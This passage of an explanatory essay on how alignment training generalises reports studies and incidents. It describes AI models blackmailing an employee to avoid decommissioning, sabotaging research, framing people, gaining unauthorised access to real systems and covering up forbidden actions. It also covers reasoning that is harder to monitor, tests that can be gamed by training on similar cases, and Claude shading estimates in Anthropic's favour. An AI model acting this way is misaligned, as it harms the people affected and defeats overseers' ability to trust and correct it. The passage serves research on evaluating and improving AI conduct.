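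OpenAI found that a pattern of activity inside a model became stronger when this kind of misalignment appeared. The model had learned the pattern from text describing bad behaviour. Researchers could make the model less aligned with its developers' intentions by directly raising the pattern's activity, and more aligned by lowering it. This is good evidence that training on a narrow task can strengthen a general tendency the model has already learned from human writing.

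A strange-world test might completely miss a model becoming hostile to users. The model could become hostile without getting any worse at working out the rules of a puzzle game, and its score would then stay the same.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic tried to produce the opposite effect, good conduct that carries over to very different situations. It had reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee.

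Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways of preventing this in older Claude models. They measured misconduct in three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The main models had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it during that training.

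Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well. In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave thoughtful advice.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misconduct |
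|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no further training.

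Training on dilemmas similar to the test reduced misconduct in the test itself, but not in separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in these audits. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

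A developer who trained a model only on cases like those in a test could get an excellent result from a model that was hardly any safer. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. The same could happen with a test of conduct in strange worlds if developers trained their models on similar worlds.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably. None of the stories were about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement from training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

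These results show that good conduct can carry over from giving advice to acting independently, even though the two are very different. But the researchers tested mainly small and medium-sized models, and only for the kinds of misconduct they had thought of. They don't claim that the same methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations.

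### How far good conduct carries

Other results from Anthropic are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He first gives practical reasons for studying this, including cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

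Anthropic reported three such incidents in July 2026. During security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In both cases the testers had intentionally run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking.

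Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were capable, and they were in a situation their testers had not planned for. A test that recorded only whether the models completed the task could have counted the same behaviour as a success.

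On the other hand, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that some corrections carry over well to new conditions. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

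These findings may be compatible with Lindsey's. Chen and colleagues started with problems that researchers could already describe and measure, and mostly asked whether correcting a problem such as deception in one setting reduced it elsewhere. It is harder to reduce kinds of misconduct that the training never mentions. There may therefore be no single answer to how well good conduct generalises, because it depends on how much the new situation differs from the training and on what the training taught.

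The values a model adopts from examples of good behaviour also depend on what it learned beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a model specification, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave. This training came after the models' initial training on text and before their training on examples of good behaviour. Two models that received identical examples could adopt different values if they had been trained on documents about different specifications.

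This resembles the maze in which an agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. A set of examples is usually consistent with several values, just as the yellow line was consistent with seeking either a colour or a shape. The documents gave the models a prior for interpreting the examples. Someone who saw only the examples and the models' good behaviour on them couldn't have predicted how the two models would differ.

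### Characters from human text

Human writing contains helpful assistants, honest accountants and murderous computers, and a language model learns to imitate all of them. Further training makes some of these characters more likely to appear. This could explain why training on insecure code had such broad effects and training on refusals to blackmail did not.

Suppose that a model starts with a 90% chance of playing a decent character and a 10% chance of playing a bad one. Each training example then changes the odds according to how likely each character would be to produce it. The figures below are invented:

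| Training example | Chance that a decent character would produce it | Chance that a bad one would | New chance of a decent character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| Insecure code, for a class on security | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Refusal to blackmail someone | 99% | 80% | 92% |
| Refusal with a thoughtful explanation | 60% | 5% | 99% |

For the insecure code, the calculation is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.15. A bare refusal changes little because even most bad characters wouldn't blackmail someone on a given occasion. A good explanation is stronger evidence of the kind of character that would give it. A network doesn't actually make this calculation, and such a story is easy to fit to known results. But it predicts broader effects from good examples that a bad character would be unlikely to produce.

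According to an interview summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans thinks that training an AI to behave well in a narrow area may lead it to behave well more broadly, a counterpart of emergent misalignment. Training on advice seems to be an example.

The situation can also change which character an AI plays. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Almost all its safety training was ordinary conversations, so it had little to guide it when it could use tools and act on its own. Adding descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations modestly improved its behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use there.

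This gap between the model and its trained character persisted in later models. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when the researchers asked what Claude believed than when they asked what the model itself believed.

Human text includes both people who blackmail and people who refuse to. If we know only that a model learned from human text, we can infer which characters it could play, but not which one it will play in a new situation.

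Human-like characters may also become a less reliable guide to a model's behavior as training changes. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that a model trained with a huge amount of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers need not act like a person with the same apparent traits, because people acquire their character and skills very differently. Such a model might still sound like a kind, slightly awkward person while solving problems by methods that no such person would use. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and how a model talks is weak evidence either way.

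### Testing conduct without a precedent

Strange worlds could still test something that familiar dilemmas can't, which is whether a model can extend human norms to cases no one has written about. A model that refuses to blackmail someone was trained on many stories about blackmail, but on none about what one owes to a creature that divides in two when startled and loses half its memories each time. To treat that creature well, the model would have to work out what harms it and then apply a norm that people have written down only for other cases. AI systems that take on new kinds of work may face similar problems.

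Researchers could test this by taking computer-generated worlds with unfamiliar rules, like those of ARC-AGI-3, and adding inhabitants whose needs the model could discover by watching them. Each world would have a fast route to the goal that harmed the inhabitants and a slower one that didn't. The score would depend only on reaching the goal, so that the model couldn't infer from it that harm mattered. The researchers would record the harm separately.

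A model might take the fast route without realising that it was harmful. To find out, the tester could copy the model's state just before the choice, ask one copy what each route would do, and let the other copy act. No one could do this with a human subject, and it avoids influencing the choice by asking the question. The result of interest would be:

knowing harm rate = (runs in which the model takes a route it knows to be harmful) / (runs in which it knows this and also knows of a harmless route)

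Suppose one model reaches the goal in 90 of 100 worlds. It understands both routes in 80 of them and knowingly takes the harmful one in 20, or 25% of the worlds where it understood both. A weaker model reaches the goal in only 50 worlds, understands both routes in 20 of them, and knowingly takes the harmful one in 5, also 25%. The stronger model knowingly took the harmful route four times as often, but only because it understood its choices more often, so counting harmful runs alone would mistake a difference in skill for a difference in aims.

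The tester could also measure conduct in other ways. For example, the tester might order the model to stop when it was about to win, or let it discover a flaw in the scoring that allowed it to claim a win without reaching the goal. The model might also find something whose effects it couldn't predict, and be able to ask before touching it.

However, the model might treat the whole test as a game. People who would never hurt an animal readily shoot monsters on a screen, and a model that sacrificed the creatures might only be playing in the same way. The tester could present the same hidden rules sometimes as a game and sometimes as the controls of a laboratory that held living organisms. The tester could also change the AI's name, since this affected Claude Sonnet 4. A model whose conduct changed greatly with the presentation would be hard to trust in an untested setting.

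Reading the model's explanations would help less than it used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester should therefore rely mainly on what the model does and, where possible, also examine its internal activity.

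Researchers would still need to check that conduct in strange worlds predicts conduct among people. They could train several equally skilled copies of one model differently, as Kutasov and colleagues did with similar dilemmas, advice and stories. They could then compare how often each copy knowingly caused harm in the strange worlds with its results in separate audits of how it treated people.

Even a good test of this kind would miss misconduct that depends on the details of human life. Evans and his colleagues asked Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Qureshi reports that Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The researchers could find this bias only by asking about real companies, including the one that made Claude.
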